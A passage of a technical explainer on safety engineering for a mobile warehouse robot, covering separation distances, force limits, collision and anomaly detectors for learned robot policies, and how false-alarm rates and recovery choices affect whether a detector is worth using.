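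SM = v₀·T − (b/2)·tm² + (a/2)·tr²,

where v₀ is the robot's speed, b its braking, tm the braking time, a any acceleration before the brakes act and tr the reaction time (some symbols are changed here for clarity). At 1.5 m/s the warehouse robot reacts for 0.3 s and brakes for 1.0 s, so T is 1.3 s. Without acceleration, SM = 1.95 − 0.75 = 1.20 m, which is the stopping distance calculated from ordinary mechanics.

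The printed formula underestimates the stopping distance when the robot is accelerating. If a faulty planner accelerates at 1.0 m/s² during the reaction time, the robot reaches 1.8 m/s and travels about 1.58 m before it stops. The formula gives only about 1.2 m because it omits the speed gained before braking. Such errors occur not only in summaries. In October 2025, the German standards institute issued a warning notice that replaced an equation for moving hazards in the German edition (DIN, 2025). It is worth checking any formula for a moving machine against a calculation of its motion.

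In the time the robot needs to stop, a person walking towards it covers 1.6 × 1.3 = 2.08 m. Together the two need 3.28 m, plus the supplements. A robot that stopped whenever someone came that close would hardly move in a busy aisle. But the distance shrinks quickly at lower speeds:

| Robot's speed | Robot travels | Person walks | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 1.20 m | 2.08 m | 3.28 m |
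| 1.0 m/s | 0.63 m | 1.55 m | 2.18 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.23 m | 1.01 m | 1.25 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.12 m | 0.80 m | 0.92 m |

In speed and separation monitoring, the safety system measures the distance to the nearest person and lowers the robot's permitted speed as that distance shrinks, so that the robot can always stop before contact. Ding and colleagues list it among the collaborative modes under ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard revised in 2025, and its companion ISO/TS 15066. ISO 13855 calls the function speed and separation control and also allows it to change the machine's path.

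On the warehouse robot, the safety PLC can use several scanner fields to slow the robot before stopping it. When someone enters the outer field, the PLC requests a speed of 0.5 m/s from the motion controller. The controller has a fixed time to reach that speed before safely limited speed takes effect. When someone enters the inner field, the PLC stops the robot. The outer field has to extend beyond 3.28 m because the robot is still moving fast when the person enters it.

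A standard for a specific type of machine takes precedence over ISO 13855 and may set different requirements. Ding and colleagues name ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks. An engineer should check the relevant standard before adopting any of these distances.

Worn brakes undermine this protection too. If the deceleration falls by half, the robot needs 1.95 m and 2.3 s to stop from full speed, and the person walks 3.68 m in that time. The required distance grows from 3.28 m to 5.63 m. The new standard includes supplements for weakening brakes, but somebody has to decide how much wear to allow for and check that the brakes never exceed that limit.

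### Limiting the force instead

At a shelf or packing table, people and robot arms may have to work within reach of each other. Ding and colleagues list two further modes for such cases. In a safety-rated monitored stop, the arm stays still while a person is in the shared space, and the safety system checks that it doesn't move. In hand guiding, the person moves the arm directly.

The fourth mode, power and force limiting, permits contact but keeps it weak enough not to injure. The thresholds in ISO/TS 15066 come from studies of what the human body can tolerate. A simple collision model shows how such a threshold leads to a speed limit. Treat the contact as a spring with stiffness k between a person of mass m₁ and a robot of mass m₂. The effective mass is μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂), and a collision at speed v produces a peak force of

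F = v·√(μk).

With an illustrative body mass of 40 kg, stiffness of 25,000 N/m and permitted peak force of 280 N, an arm that acts like a 5 kg mass may move at up to 0.84 m/s. A 200 kg platform may drive at only 0.31 m/s, and at 1.5 m/s it would hit with a peak force of about 1,370 N. Force limiting therefore suits the light arm while the platform is parked, but not the moving robot.

The model describes a free collision, in which the person can be pushed away. If the arm instead traps a hand against a shelf, the force lasts as long as the motor keeps pushing, so the drive has to limit its torque and reverse or release. The shape of the load also matters, because a force that is harmless from a padded arm can cut if it acts through the corner of a metal container. The safety PLC has no input for what the gripper is holding.

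### Safe movement without knowledge of the task

The protective stop requires no information about the route, the order or the container. The safety PLC checks that the field is clear, the speed is below the limit and the arm is folded. These checks apply to every command, whether it comes from a well-tested planner, a badly trained policy or an attacker who has taken over the main computer, as long as none of them can change the PLC's program or bypass its outputs.

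The same approach works for the moving arm. If the wheels are turning and the switch doesn't signal that the arm is folded, the safety PLC stops the robot. The software rules in ROSMonitoring could permit a drive just before an accepted arm movement began. The switch catches this case because it responds to the arm's position instead of the order of the messages. But it responds only once the arm has started to move, so the arm may extend beyond the robot's footprint while the robot brakes.

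If the planner freezes, the safety PLC prevents a collision with a person in the scanner's field but may never detect the freeze. The robot would still drive off the edge of a loading dock unless someone had specified a function to prevent it.

This simplicity causes many unnecessary stops. The scanner can't distinguish a person from a pallet, or someone walking into the robot's path from someone about to turn into the next aisle. The system therefore treats every object in the field as a person, and the separation distance is calculated as if every person walks straight at the robot until the robot stops.

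The time lost to stops depends heavily on how the robot restarts. Suppose people enter the stopping field twelve times an hour. If the robot continues by itself and loses 8 s each time, it loses about 1.6 minutes an hour. If someone has to come and press a reset button, which takes two minutes, it loses 24 minutes an hour.

The shelf causes a harder problem. At 0.3 m/s the field has to reach 0.92 m ahead, but the robot has to drive closer than that to pick up a container, so the scanner detects the shelf as an obstacle. The engineer can let the safety PLC switch to a very short field when the robot docks, but if the docking signal comes from the navigation software, a software error can shrink the field in the middle of an aisle. A safer design allows the short field only when a certified speed measurement is below 0.1 m/s. At that speed the robot needs about 3 cm to stop, but someone can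 still walk into it, so the design also has to limit the contact force.

Frequent stops also affect how people behave. Tests by DGUV and its research institute, some of them in virtual reality, found large differences between operators: cautious ones kept extra distance from the detection zone, while others optimised their routes and accepted zone violations if these didn't reduce productivity much. DGUV warns that unwanted violations create an incentive to tamper with the protection. It recommends fitting the zone closely to the hazard, avoiding corners that protrude into natural walking paths, and combining floor markings with a warning area. Slowing the warehouse robot in busy aisles could also help, since at 0.5 m/s it needs little more than a third of the distance it needs at full speed.

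## Detecting abnormal behaviour from sensor data

The warehouse robot's safety scanner measures a single plane near the floor, so its protective field can stay clear even when the raised arm bumps into someone leaning over a shelf. The safety PLC also has no input that would show a learned policy closing the gripper next to a container instead of around it. Anomaly detectors can react to such events. Engineers can define normal behaviour for these detectors using equations of motion, recordings of healthy runs or, for a learned policy, signals from inside its neural network.

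### A collision detector without a skin sensor

A residual is the difference between a measurement and the value that a model predicts for a healthy machine. A robot arm has no touch sensors in its surface, but a collision changes how it moves for a given motor torque. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) surveys ways to detect this change. The intuitive method is to compare the motor torque with the expected torque, but the torque varies so much in normal movement that a threshold is hard to set. Other methods need the arm's acceleration. Encoders measure only position, so the software has to differentiate the position twice, which amplifies noise. With one reading per millisecond and position errors of up to 0.0001 radians, the calculated acceleration can be wrong by as much as 400 rad/s².

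The survey's preferred methods include one based on momentum, which requires only the velocity. Take a single joint with moment of inertia I that turns at speed ω. Its momentum is p = Iω, and it changes at the rate

ṗ = u + τ_ext, with u = τ_m − τ_f − τ_g.

Here τ_m is the motor torque (calculated from the current), τ_f the friction, τ_g the torque due to gravity and τ_ext the torque from a collision. The software can calculate u but not τ_ext. It therefore runs an observer, a small simulation with its own momentum estimate p̂, and corrects the estimate with the residual r:

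r = K(p − p̂), where p̂ changes at the rate u + r.

Differentiating r and inserting both rates gives

ṙ = K(u + τ_ext − u − r) = K(τ_ext − r).

The known torques cancel. Without contact the residual stays at zero, and during contact it moves towards the collision torque. For a constant torque that begins at time zero,

r(t) = τ_ext(1 − e^(−Kt)).

In an arm with several joints, the inertia depends on the pose, and the joints exert forces on one another. Haddadin and colleagues write the momentum as p = M(q)q̇, where q contains the joint angles and M(q) is the inertia matrix, and add the coupling forces to u. The result holds for each joint separately. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025), on legged robots, combines the joints' residuals into one magnitude and declares a collision when that magnitude exceeds a threshold. Haddadin and colleagues say that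 commercial arms from KUKA, Franka Emika and ABB use their methods.

With K = 50 per second and a threshold of 6 Nm, a collision torque of 15 Nm triggers the alarm after 10 ms. A torque of 7 Nm takes 39 ms, and one of 5 Nm never triggers it. Raising K to 200 per second cuts the detection time for 15 Nm to less than 3 ms but lets more measurement noise through. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) describes this trade-off and warns that the wrong setting can cause false contact alarms.

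Even an instant alarm could do little to reduce the force of the first impact. In the spring model used earlier for force limiting, an arm that acts like a 5 kg mass reaches its peak force 21 ms after contact, too soon for most drives to stop it. The speed limit therefore has to keep that first peak harmless. The collision detector is more useful after the peak, when the motor would otherwise keep pressing a hand against the shelf.

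### How friction and payload set the threshold

The calculation assumed that u was correct. If the software overestimates u by e, the residual settles at τ_ext − e, so the detector registers a contact of −e when nobody is touching the arm. *Collision Isolation and Identification Using Proprioceptive Sensing for Parallel Robots* (2023) also includes gravity and friction in the model, and its derivation of the observer's simple behaviour depends on these terms being approximately correct.

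For the warehouse robot's shoulder joint, illustrative errors might be:

| Source of error | Torque |
|---|---|
| Friction in a cold gearbox | 2.0 Nm |
| Container 0.5 kg heavier than recorded, held 0.6 m from the joint | 2.9 Nm |
| Measurement noise | 1.0 Nm |
| Total | 5.9 Nm |

The threshold is 6 Nm because it has to exceed the total error. When the errors cancel, a push of 10 N at the gripper is enough to trigger an alarm. When they all act against the collision torque, the push has to reach about 20 N at the gripper, or 60 N if it hits the arm 0.2 m from the joint. A push directed at the joint's axis produces no torque at that joint, although other joints may register it.

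If the observer's model does not include the weight of a 3 kg container, the residual jumps to almost 18 Nm and the arm raises an alarm at every pick. Weighing each container with the arm at rest and updating the model is better than raising the threshold to 20 Nm, which would make the detector far less sensitive to contact with people. With the updated model, the arm can also detect a dropped container. It could detect a leak, but only after the container had lost about a kilogram, and regular reweighing would hide the loss.

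The residual doesn't show what caused it. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) treats the estimated force as the sum of the collision force and all other disturbances, then tries to separate the two. In his lecture slides *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)*, De Luca derives the same residual for weak or failed motors. In one of his simulations, two motors lost their torque for several seconds. The joint positions gave no clear sign of this, but the residuals reproduced the missing torque.

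De Luca also tested a 10% power loss on a laboratory pendulum. Motor noise made a threshold alone unreliable, so the software declared a fault only after the residual had stayed above the threshold for 0.02 s. Noise and model error can also build up over time and cause false alarms. To prevent this, *A Modal-Space Formulation for Momentum Observer Contact Estimation* (2025), on flexible snake-like robots, restarts the calculation regularly.

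Slow hazards allow much longer averaging. For the brakes, the residual is the expected deceleration of 1.5 m/s² minus the measured one. If individual stops scatter by 0.15 m/s² (one standard deviation), a loss of 0.1 m/s² cannot be reliably detected from a single stop. Averaging 25 independent stops reduces the scatter to 0.03 m/s², which makes the loss easy to detect. However, a week on a dusty floor lowers all 25 measurements together and looks just like wear. An observer that keeps adapting its friction model has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a failing gearbox as the model gradually adjusts to the fault.

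### Distance from the recorded data

When there is no good equation but there are many hours of recordings, a statistical detector can score each new reading by how poorly it fits those recordings. Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018), in *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection*, point out that "anomalous" can mean extreme, isolated from other data, or inconsistent with a trusted model. Different scores measure different things, as two signals from the warehouse robot show.

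Suppose that its speed in the recordings averages 0.9 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, and its motor current averages 5 A with a standard deviation of 1 A. The two usually rise together, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. Let z₁ and z₂ be the number of standard deviations by which a new speed and current differ from their averages. The Mahalanobis distance D takes the correlation into account:

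D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − ρ²).

At 1.2 m/s and 4 A, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1. Then D² = (1 + 1.8 + 1)/0.19 = 20, so D is about 4.5. A detector with a threshold of 4.3 raises an alarm at this reading. If the recordings follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, only 1 healthy reading in 10,000 has a D above that threshold.

A different score, reconstruction error, measures how much of a reading is lost when the detector compresses it to fewer numbers and then restores it. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress and restore camera images or hundreds of signals. With two signals, the detector can keep just the average of z₁ and z₂ and restore both values as that average. The table compares the scores for three readings.

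| Speed | Current | z₁, z₂ | Mahalanobis distance | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 7 A | 2, 2 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 1.2 m/s | 4 A | 1, −1 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 2.7 m/s | 11 A | 6, 6 | 6.2 | 0 |

Neither score flags ordinary driving at full speed, but both flag the reading at 1.2 m/s, where speed and current are each unremarkable but their combination is unusual. At 2.7 m/s the robot is moving almost twice as fast as it should, yet the reconstruction is perfect because speed and current have kept their usual relation. A large autoencoder can also reconstruct unfamiliar data well, so a simple limit on each important signal is still worthwhile.

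The unusual combination could come from a wheel slipping on oil, or from a gentle downhill ramp that is missing from the recordings. Gupta and his colleagues give the example of a robot designed for flat floors that suddenly has to work on a slope. They criticise existing detectors for modelling normal behaviour without checking whether the underlying assumptions still hold. A detector can also miss a real fault. If the brakes were already worn when the engineers made the recordings, weak braking counts as normal.

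### A threshold from 99 successful runs

Real data rarely follow a bell curve, so the figure of 1 in 10,000 may be badly wrong. Conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming a particular distribution. Suppose engineers record 99 successful picks that were not used to train the detector. They take the highest score from each pick and use the 95th smallest of these 99 scores as the threshold.

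Now the robot makes another successful pick under the same conditions. Its peak brings the total to 100 and is equally likely to hold any rank among them. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the five largest, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5 in 100. For n recorded runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the peak at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A rate of 1% requires at least 99 runs, and 0.1% requires at least 999.

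The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have recorded. With one particular set, the true rate could easily be 3% or 8%. The 5% is also a rate per run, so a robot that picks 60 containers an hour would raise up to three false alarms an hour on average.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use a version whose threshold varies over the course of a run, because scores can rise and fall naturally as a task proceeds. They state that the bound requires the new run and the recorded ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. New packaging, winter light or a retrained policy breaks this condition.

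The bound does not limit how many failures the detector misses, because the 99 runs include no failures. A detector that outputs random numbers would satisfy the bound while raising an alarm in 5% of both successful and failed runs.

### From a rate per check to alarms per hour

Suppliers may instead state the false-alarm probability per check, which makes it look tiny. A detector that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. At a false-alarm chance of 1 in 10,000 per check, it raises

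36,000 × 0.0001 = 3.6

false alarms an hour on average. A fleet of 20 robots would produce 72. To limit one robot to a single false alarm per eight-hour shift, the chance per check has to fall to 1 in 288,000.

The average holds even if the checks depend on one another, but the alarms can cluster. A reflection that lasts two seconds can cause 20 alarms in a row, followed by hours of quiet. Requiring three suspicious checks in a row therefore filters out isolated noise but not the reflection. It also delays a correct alarm by 0.2 s, during which the robot travels 0.30 m at full speed.

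If a real failure occurs once in 100 hours, staff receive about 360 false alarms for each real one. Gupta and his colleagues report that high false-alarm rates overload operators and reduce their trust in the robot. They add that the usual remedy, hiding alarms until they have persisted for some time, can also suppress a genuine alarm that occurs only once. Whether the robot itself should act on every alarm depends on the consequences of stopping.

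### Inconsistent plans and unfamiliar scenes

A learned policy can fail even when every motor and sensor works correctly. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. They often plan a short sequence of movements, carry out part of it and then plan again.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which combines two signals. The first, STAC, compares a policy's successive plans where they overlap in time. A policy that plans to reach around the left of a box and a moment later around the right is behaving erratically. STAC can miss mistakes that a policy makes consistently, such as pressing a closed gripper against a shelf. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to assess from camera images whether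 the task is progressing. Agia tested Sentinel in simulated tasks such as closing a box, and on a real robot that tucked in a chair.

Sentinel is easy to set up because it doesn't need examples of failure. However, it offers no formal guarantee of detecting a failure, for the same reason that the 99 successful runs offer no guarantee.

FIPER also learns from successful runs. It combines two signals, the novelty of the camera image and the uncertainty of the planned actions, on the reasoning that an unfamiliar scene matters less if the policy still produces a definite plan. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compares both approaches with its own detector on three tasks with a real robot. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't, so random guessing would score 50%.

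| Detector | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 61% | 72% | 55% |
| FIPER | 51% | 76% | 80% |
| SAFE | 69% | 89% | 68% |
| ReAP | 71% | 90% | 80% |

STAC's results aren't enough to judge Sentinel, because the comparison left out the vision-language model and Agia developed Sentinel for a different type of policy. In four simulated settings, FIPER's balanced accuracy ranged from 60% to 87%, and its first alarm came on average 49% to 81% of the way through a failed run, with a missed failure counted as 100%.

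An early average alarm time alone is weak evidence that a detector works well. Another detector in the same tests raised its alarms after an average of 16% of the run, but its balanced accuracy was 53%, which suggests that it reacted to good and bad runs almost alike.

### Learning from failed runs

SAFE, a detector from 2025, trains a classifier on the policy's activations from successful and failed runs. Activations are the numbers that the policy's neural network calculates between input and output. The labels are a problem because each one applies to a whole run. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE labels the correct grasp as part of a failure.

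Park and his colleagues designed Hide-and-Seek to find the relevant moment without anyone marking it. Their training method requires the highest score in a failed run to exceed the highest score in a successful one. It also finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and requires the average score after that rise to be higher than the average before it.

Hide-and-Seek was tested in two simulators, LIBERO and VLABench, and on a six-joint xArm. On the real arm, its balanced accuracy was 91% to 97%, even for tasks absent from the detector's training. The better version of SAFE scored 99% on familiar cube tasks and 80% on new ones. In simulation, Hide-and-Seek scored 71% to 89% on new tasks, depending on the policy and simulator.

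These figures average over settings that allow false alarms in 15%, 20% and 25% of successful runs. At 60 picks an hour, even the strictest setting would allow nine false alarms an hour. Balanced accuracy also combines missed failures and false alarms into one number, so a value of 83% could mean that the detector catches 86% of failures with false alarms in 20% of successful runs, or 71% of failures with false alarms in 5%.

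The alarms came close to when the failure began, according to annotations by a language model. This is early enough to stop a robot from continuing with an empty gripper, but perhaps too late to keep it from dropping the container.

### Falling behind schedule

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use the activations to estimate how much of the task remains. Their probe is a weighted sum of activations, trained only on successful runs, in which the remaining share falls steadily from 1 to 0. The detector then compares the estimate with the schedule of an average successful run:

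score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/T),

where t is the elapsed time and T the average duration. Suppose that a pick usually takes 20 s. After 12 s, 40% should remain. If the probe estimates 70%, the score is 0.30, and the detector raises an alarm if the threshold is lower. A policy that is ahead of schedule never triggers one.

The researchers tested the probe on 600 simulated runs in VLABench, half of them failures, with a VLA called π0.5. They compared it with SAFE and with Robometer, a vision-language model with four billion parameters that estimates progress from video. With the threshold set for false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the results were:

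| Detector | Failures detected by halfway | Failures detected by the end | Average time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 19% | 64% | 60% of the run |
| SAFE, judging each moment separately | 8% | 77% | 75% of the run |
| SAFE, with a memory of earlier moments | 37% | 72% | 53% of the run |
| Robometer, as supplied | 8% | 33% | 67% of the run |
| Robometer, after training on these tasks | 34% | 72% | 56% of the run |

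All five detectors missed at least 23% of the failures, and most of the detections came in the second half of the run. The probe has the advantage of needing no failed runs and only 0.026 ms of computing time per check. SAFE caught more failures, but it first needed 300 failed runs, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not with people nearby.

The results on a real Franka arm are harder to interpret. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often a moment after a failure received a higher score than a moment from successful operation, where 50% is chance. They report an average of 78% for the probe, the highest of any detector. But the unweighted average of the probe's values for the six tasks is only 72%, compared with 76% for a detector based on unfamiliar activations. The published averages may weight the tasks differently, but the ranking depends on the weighting.

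The probe scored 26% on pouring coffee beans, much worse than chance, but 84% in a separate test where its training data excluded that task. With 20 runs per task, such swings are a reason not to trust any single figure.

### Predicting the result of the next movement

Most of these detectors assess only the present moment, when the harmful movement may already have begun. Liu and colleagues designed ReAP to assess upcoming movements as well. One part estimates the risk of failure from the current camera image. The other predicts what the image features will be after the policy's proposed movements and estimates the risk of failure from that prediction. Either part can raise an alarm.

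The prediction depends on the proposed movements. When the researchers replaced them with movements from another run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. However, looking ahead gave little extra warning. With one policy, the predictor alone raised its first alarm on average 41% of the way through a failed run, compared with 45% for the part that judges the current image. With another policy, both figures were about 46%.

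The combined detector was faster, with an average of 41% across four simulated settings and a balanced accuracy of 80%. Part of this speed comes from having two detectors that can each raise an alarm. If engineers allow each detector false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the combined detector can raise false alarms in up to 10% of them.

On the real robot, the researchers recorded ReAP's alarms without letting them change the movement. The tests therefore show how well it recognises failing runs but not how many failures it could have prevented. It is also unclear how many failures the other detectors could have prevented, because an alarm time given as a percentage of the run doesn't show whether the alarm came before or after the damage. An alarm 12 s into a 20 s pick is a useful warning if the container falls at 15 s, but a missed detection if it falls at 10 s.

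### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

When the warehouse receives containers in a new colour, every camera image of them is unusual, but none shows a danger. Park and his colleagues measured a similar effect with a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. With one policy, its balanced accuracy was 67% on familiar tasks and 51% on new ones, so it could barely distinguish success from failure on the new tasks. Gupta and his colleagues note that a robot can often behave anomalously without failing.

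A harmful event can also look entirely normal. When the robot sets the leaking container down beside the heater, the joint torques match the model, the plans are consistent and the task finishes on schedule. In a milder case from the laboratory, Bhardwaj and colleagues explain that the coffee beans can spill by chance even when the policy's movements are normal, and that the spill may occupy only a small part of the image.

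Training can make this worse. In the tests of learned policies, "failure" means that the robot didn't complete its task as specified, so the delivery to the heater counts as a success. Engineers who collect successful runs automatically would add it to the training data, and the detector would learn to treat it as normal. A robot that fails to grasp a cube also counts as a failure, even though nobody is in danger. High accuracy in these tests is therefore evidence that a detector can save time and prevent breakage, but not that it can protect people.

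### Asking a larger model what the scene means

A large vision-language model can judge meaning, so it could connect a flammability label with a heater even if no recording contains the two together. Neither a distance nor a progress estimate can do this. However, the measured performance of vision-language models is still modest.

Park and his colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with eight billion parameters, to judge each moment of simulated runs. It had a balanced accuracy of 71% and took 2.343 s per judgement, compared with 84% and 0.001 s for Hide-and-Seek. At full speed, the warehouse robot travels 3.5 m in 2.343 s. Robometer took about 0.55 s per check, during which the robot would travel 0.83 m. It detected only a third of the failures until the researchers trained it on successes and failures from the same tasks.

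The test was strict with Qwen because a single judgement of "failure" marked the whole run as failed. If a model wrongly marks 1% of images as failures and its errors are independent, 63% of successful runs with 100 images will trigger a false alarm. A better rule for combining the judgements could help, and so could a larger model, since eight billion parameters is small by current standards. But a larger model usually needs more time or a remote server. The tests also measured only whether a model recognises an unfinished task, so they give no error rate for recognising a fire hazard.

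In the container example, the robot can wait for the answer before it opens its gripper. But if the liquid is colourless and the label faces the shelf, the image won't show what the container holds, however good the image analysis is.

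## Choosing what happens after an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on the hazard, the machine and where the machine is at the time. Keeping the gripper closed is a good response while a warehouse robot waits for a decision about a leaking container, but it does not protect a person in the aisle.

### Five responses and their conditions

After an alarm the robot can carry on and log the event, slow down, stop, try to recover, or call a person.

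| Response | Safe only if | Suitable case | Unsuitable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue and log | Someone reads the log before the hazard becomes unrecoverable | Brakes slightly weaker than last month | A person in the robot's path |
| Slow down | Lower speed reduces the hazard, and the brakes still work | A person in the outer scanner field | The leaking container, which merely reaches the heater later |
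| Stop | The robot is safe where it stands, with the load it is holding | Frozen planner in an open aisle | In front of a fire exit |
| Recover | The parts needed for the recovery still work, and the space is clear | Folding an arm that moved during a drive | A failed scanner, because the robot can't check the space around the arm |
| Call a person | The robot stays safe until someone responds | A label the camera can't read | Anything that gets worse within seconds |

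The robot often can't determine what caused the alarm. A sudden jump in a joint's torque residual can mean the arm has hit someone or the container is heavier than recorded. If the arm freezes, it may keep a hand trapped against the shelf, and if it opens the gripper, it may drop the container on someone's foot. Moving the arm back a few centimetres along the path it just travelled is reasonable in either case, because that space was free a moment ago.

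The response also depends on how far the task has progressed. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, an opinion piece in the trade press, points out that stopping halfway through a physical action can create a risk of its own, and recommends that engineers define approved exit states in advance. Existing industry standards for packaging machines and batch processes may already define some of these exits, but engineers should check what they cover. For the warehouse robot's pick, the exits might be:

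- While the arm is approaching the shelf, it withdraws.
- If the gripper has closed but the container still stands fully on the shelf, the gripper opens and the arm withdraws.
- If the container is halfway off the shelf, the arm pushes it back or finishes pulling it out, because it could tip if the arm let go.
- Once the container is on the robot, the robot stops and holds it.

Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes a withdrawn permission from a fault. If a supervisor cancels the delivery to the heater, every part of the robot still works, so it has time for an orderly exit. If the arm's motor has failed, the robot can no longer use some of the exits above.

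### What the robot could still have done

An alarm during a failing task is useful only if some response can still help. Researchers can check this in a simulator, where, unlike on a real robot, they can rewind the task. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,562 attempts by simulated robot arms, of which 262 failed. The arms were controlled by two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. The researchers saved the complete state of the robot and its policy every 8 or 10 steps, then restarted the simulation from these states 128,340 times.

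In each restart, or branch, either the policy continued immediately or a fixed recovery script ran first. The script froze the arm, lowered and released an object if the recorded gripper command called for it, pulled the arm back and returned control to the policy. Each branch had only the time left from the original attempt, which ended after 220 steps. The researchers counted a state as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

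OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 attempts at LIBERO-Plus, a varied set of tasks. In 14 of these failures, at least one saved state was recoverable by continuing. Adding the script as a second option raised the number to 34. In the other 32, neither continuing nor the script met the criterion at any saved state, so even after a very early alarm, the only option would have been to start over.

The last chance usually came early, at a median of step 44 when the policy continued and step 64 when it ran the script. Every monitor tested raised its alarm after the last chance to continue in more than half of the failures where the comparison was possible. These late alarms partly reflect how early the attempts went wrong, since alarms at random times also came too late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures.

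With π0.5, running the recovery script and letting the policy continue each gave a recoverable state in 25 of 55 failures. The script did worse than continuing when the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding errors to its movements. Recoverable failures fell from 50 to 43 out of 51 in one setting, and from 51 to 41 out of 87 in another. The script uses 20 to 30 steps and may release an object that the arm was holding well, which could explain the loss. Engineers therefore have to test a recovery routine on the policy it will serve, including on attempts where the policy would have recovered by itself.

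### The false-alarm rate at which a reset stops paying

The simplest response is to give up the attempt, reset the scene and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when this saves time overall. Their unit of time is the time one reset takes.

A failed attempt requires a reset anyway. An early alarm saves only the time the robot would have spent on a hopeless attempt. A false alarm causes a reset nobody needed, followed by another attempt that may itself fail. Let

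- p be the share of attempts that fail,
- d the share of failures that trigger an alarm,
- s the average time saved per detected failure, in resets,
- L the average cost of a false alarm, in resets, and
- f the share of otherwise successful attempts that trigger a false alarm.

The alarms save p·d·s per attempt and cost (1 − p)·f·L. The two are equal when the false-alarm rate is

f* = p/(1 − p) · d·s/L.

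Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate s as c(T_f − t_d), where c is the cost of one step, T_f the length of a failed attempt and t_d the time of the alarm. L is the cost of the reset plus the expected cost of completing the task from the start, minus the time the interrupted attempt would still have taken.

Suppose 10% of the warehouse robot's picks fail and the detector catches 80% of these failures. Each detection saves 0.4 resets' worth of time, and each false alarm wastes 1.2 resets' worth. In 1,000 picks there are 100 failures, and the 80 detected ones save 32 resets' worth of time. That saving would offset 32/1.2, or about 27, false alarms among the 900 successful picks, so the break-even false-alarm rate is about 3.0%. At a rate of 5%, 45 false alarms would waste 54 resets' worth of time, and the warehouse would be better off without the detector.

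The measured savings were smaller than in this example. One monitor counted the steps since the arm had last moved more than a centimetre. With OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, it detected 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, so each detection saved about 0.09 resets. Its false-alarm rate was 7.25%, well above the break-even rate of 1.01%. When its alarms were acted on, a completed task took the equivalent of about 0.38 resets, up 28% from about 0.30.

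Even if a detector recognised every failure at the first step, false alarms would be acceptable in only 2.8% to 3.3% of successful attempts with OpenVLA-OFT, and 2.0% to 2.4% with π0.5. Researchers commonly tune their detectors for a 5% false-alarm rate, which is above both limits.

Standard measures of a detector's quality don't reveal this problem. The group applied five measures of accuracy and timing to 15 combinations of monitor and test set, and the monitor passed in 61 of the 75 cases. Yet none of the 15 combinations had a reliably lower cost than never intervening. On the OpenVLA-OFT tasks, a rule that used no sensors and gave up at step 168 had almost the same cost as never intervening, and a much lower cost than the monitor that counted steps without progress.

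Running the recovery script after an alarm, instead of resetting, reduced the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, though this still didn't establish a saving in the two main settings. Alarms were also more valuable when the policy failed more often. With the weakened policies, a monitor modelled on SAFE reduced the cost in three of six tests, and the largest saving came in a setting where 34% of attempts failed. This is because the ratio p/(1 − p) in the formula, where p is the failure rate, rises from about 0.16 at OpenVLA-OFT's normal failure rate to 0.52 at 34%. A detector that reduces the cost with a poor policy may therefore increase it after the policy improves.

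These numbers come from simulation, with penalties that the researchers chose. The conclusion about the step-counting monitor held when they varied the penalty for time tenfold. A bigger limitation is that all 262 failures were timeouts that caused no damage, so an early alarm had none to prevent.

### Adding harm to the calculation

The formula counts time and resets, and it takes only a small change to include damage. Let h be the average harm prevented per detected failure and g the average harm caused by a false alarm, both expressed in resets:

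f* = p/(1 − p) · d(s + h)/(L + g).

If one in 200 of the detected failures would have caused damage worth 1,000 resets, and the alarm always came in time to prevent it, h would be 5. The break-even rate in the warehouse example would rise from 3.0% to 40%. If only one alarm in ten came in time, h would be 0.5 and the break-even rate would be 6.7%.

Stops can cause damage too. If h = 5 and one false alarm in 1,000 also causes damage equivalent to 1,000 resets, perhaps because a pallet truck runs into the stationary robot, then g is 1 and the rate falls from 40% to about 22%. These inputs are invented, but the example shows that rare events that cause heavy damage can dominate the result. Warehouses have the least data on these events.

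Applying the formula to injuries requires deciding how many resets are as bad as a crushed hand, and few people would want to defend such a number. Machinery standards avoid this by setting a required reliability for the safety function, regardless of how much production is lost to stops. The formula makes sense for alarms that protect time and equipment, and for choosing between designs that already meet the safety requirement.

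### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

A wheeled robot on a level floor can usually stop and switch off, but a walking humanoid falls if it loses power. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap, because machinery standards assume that removing a machine's energy makes it safe.

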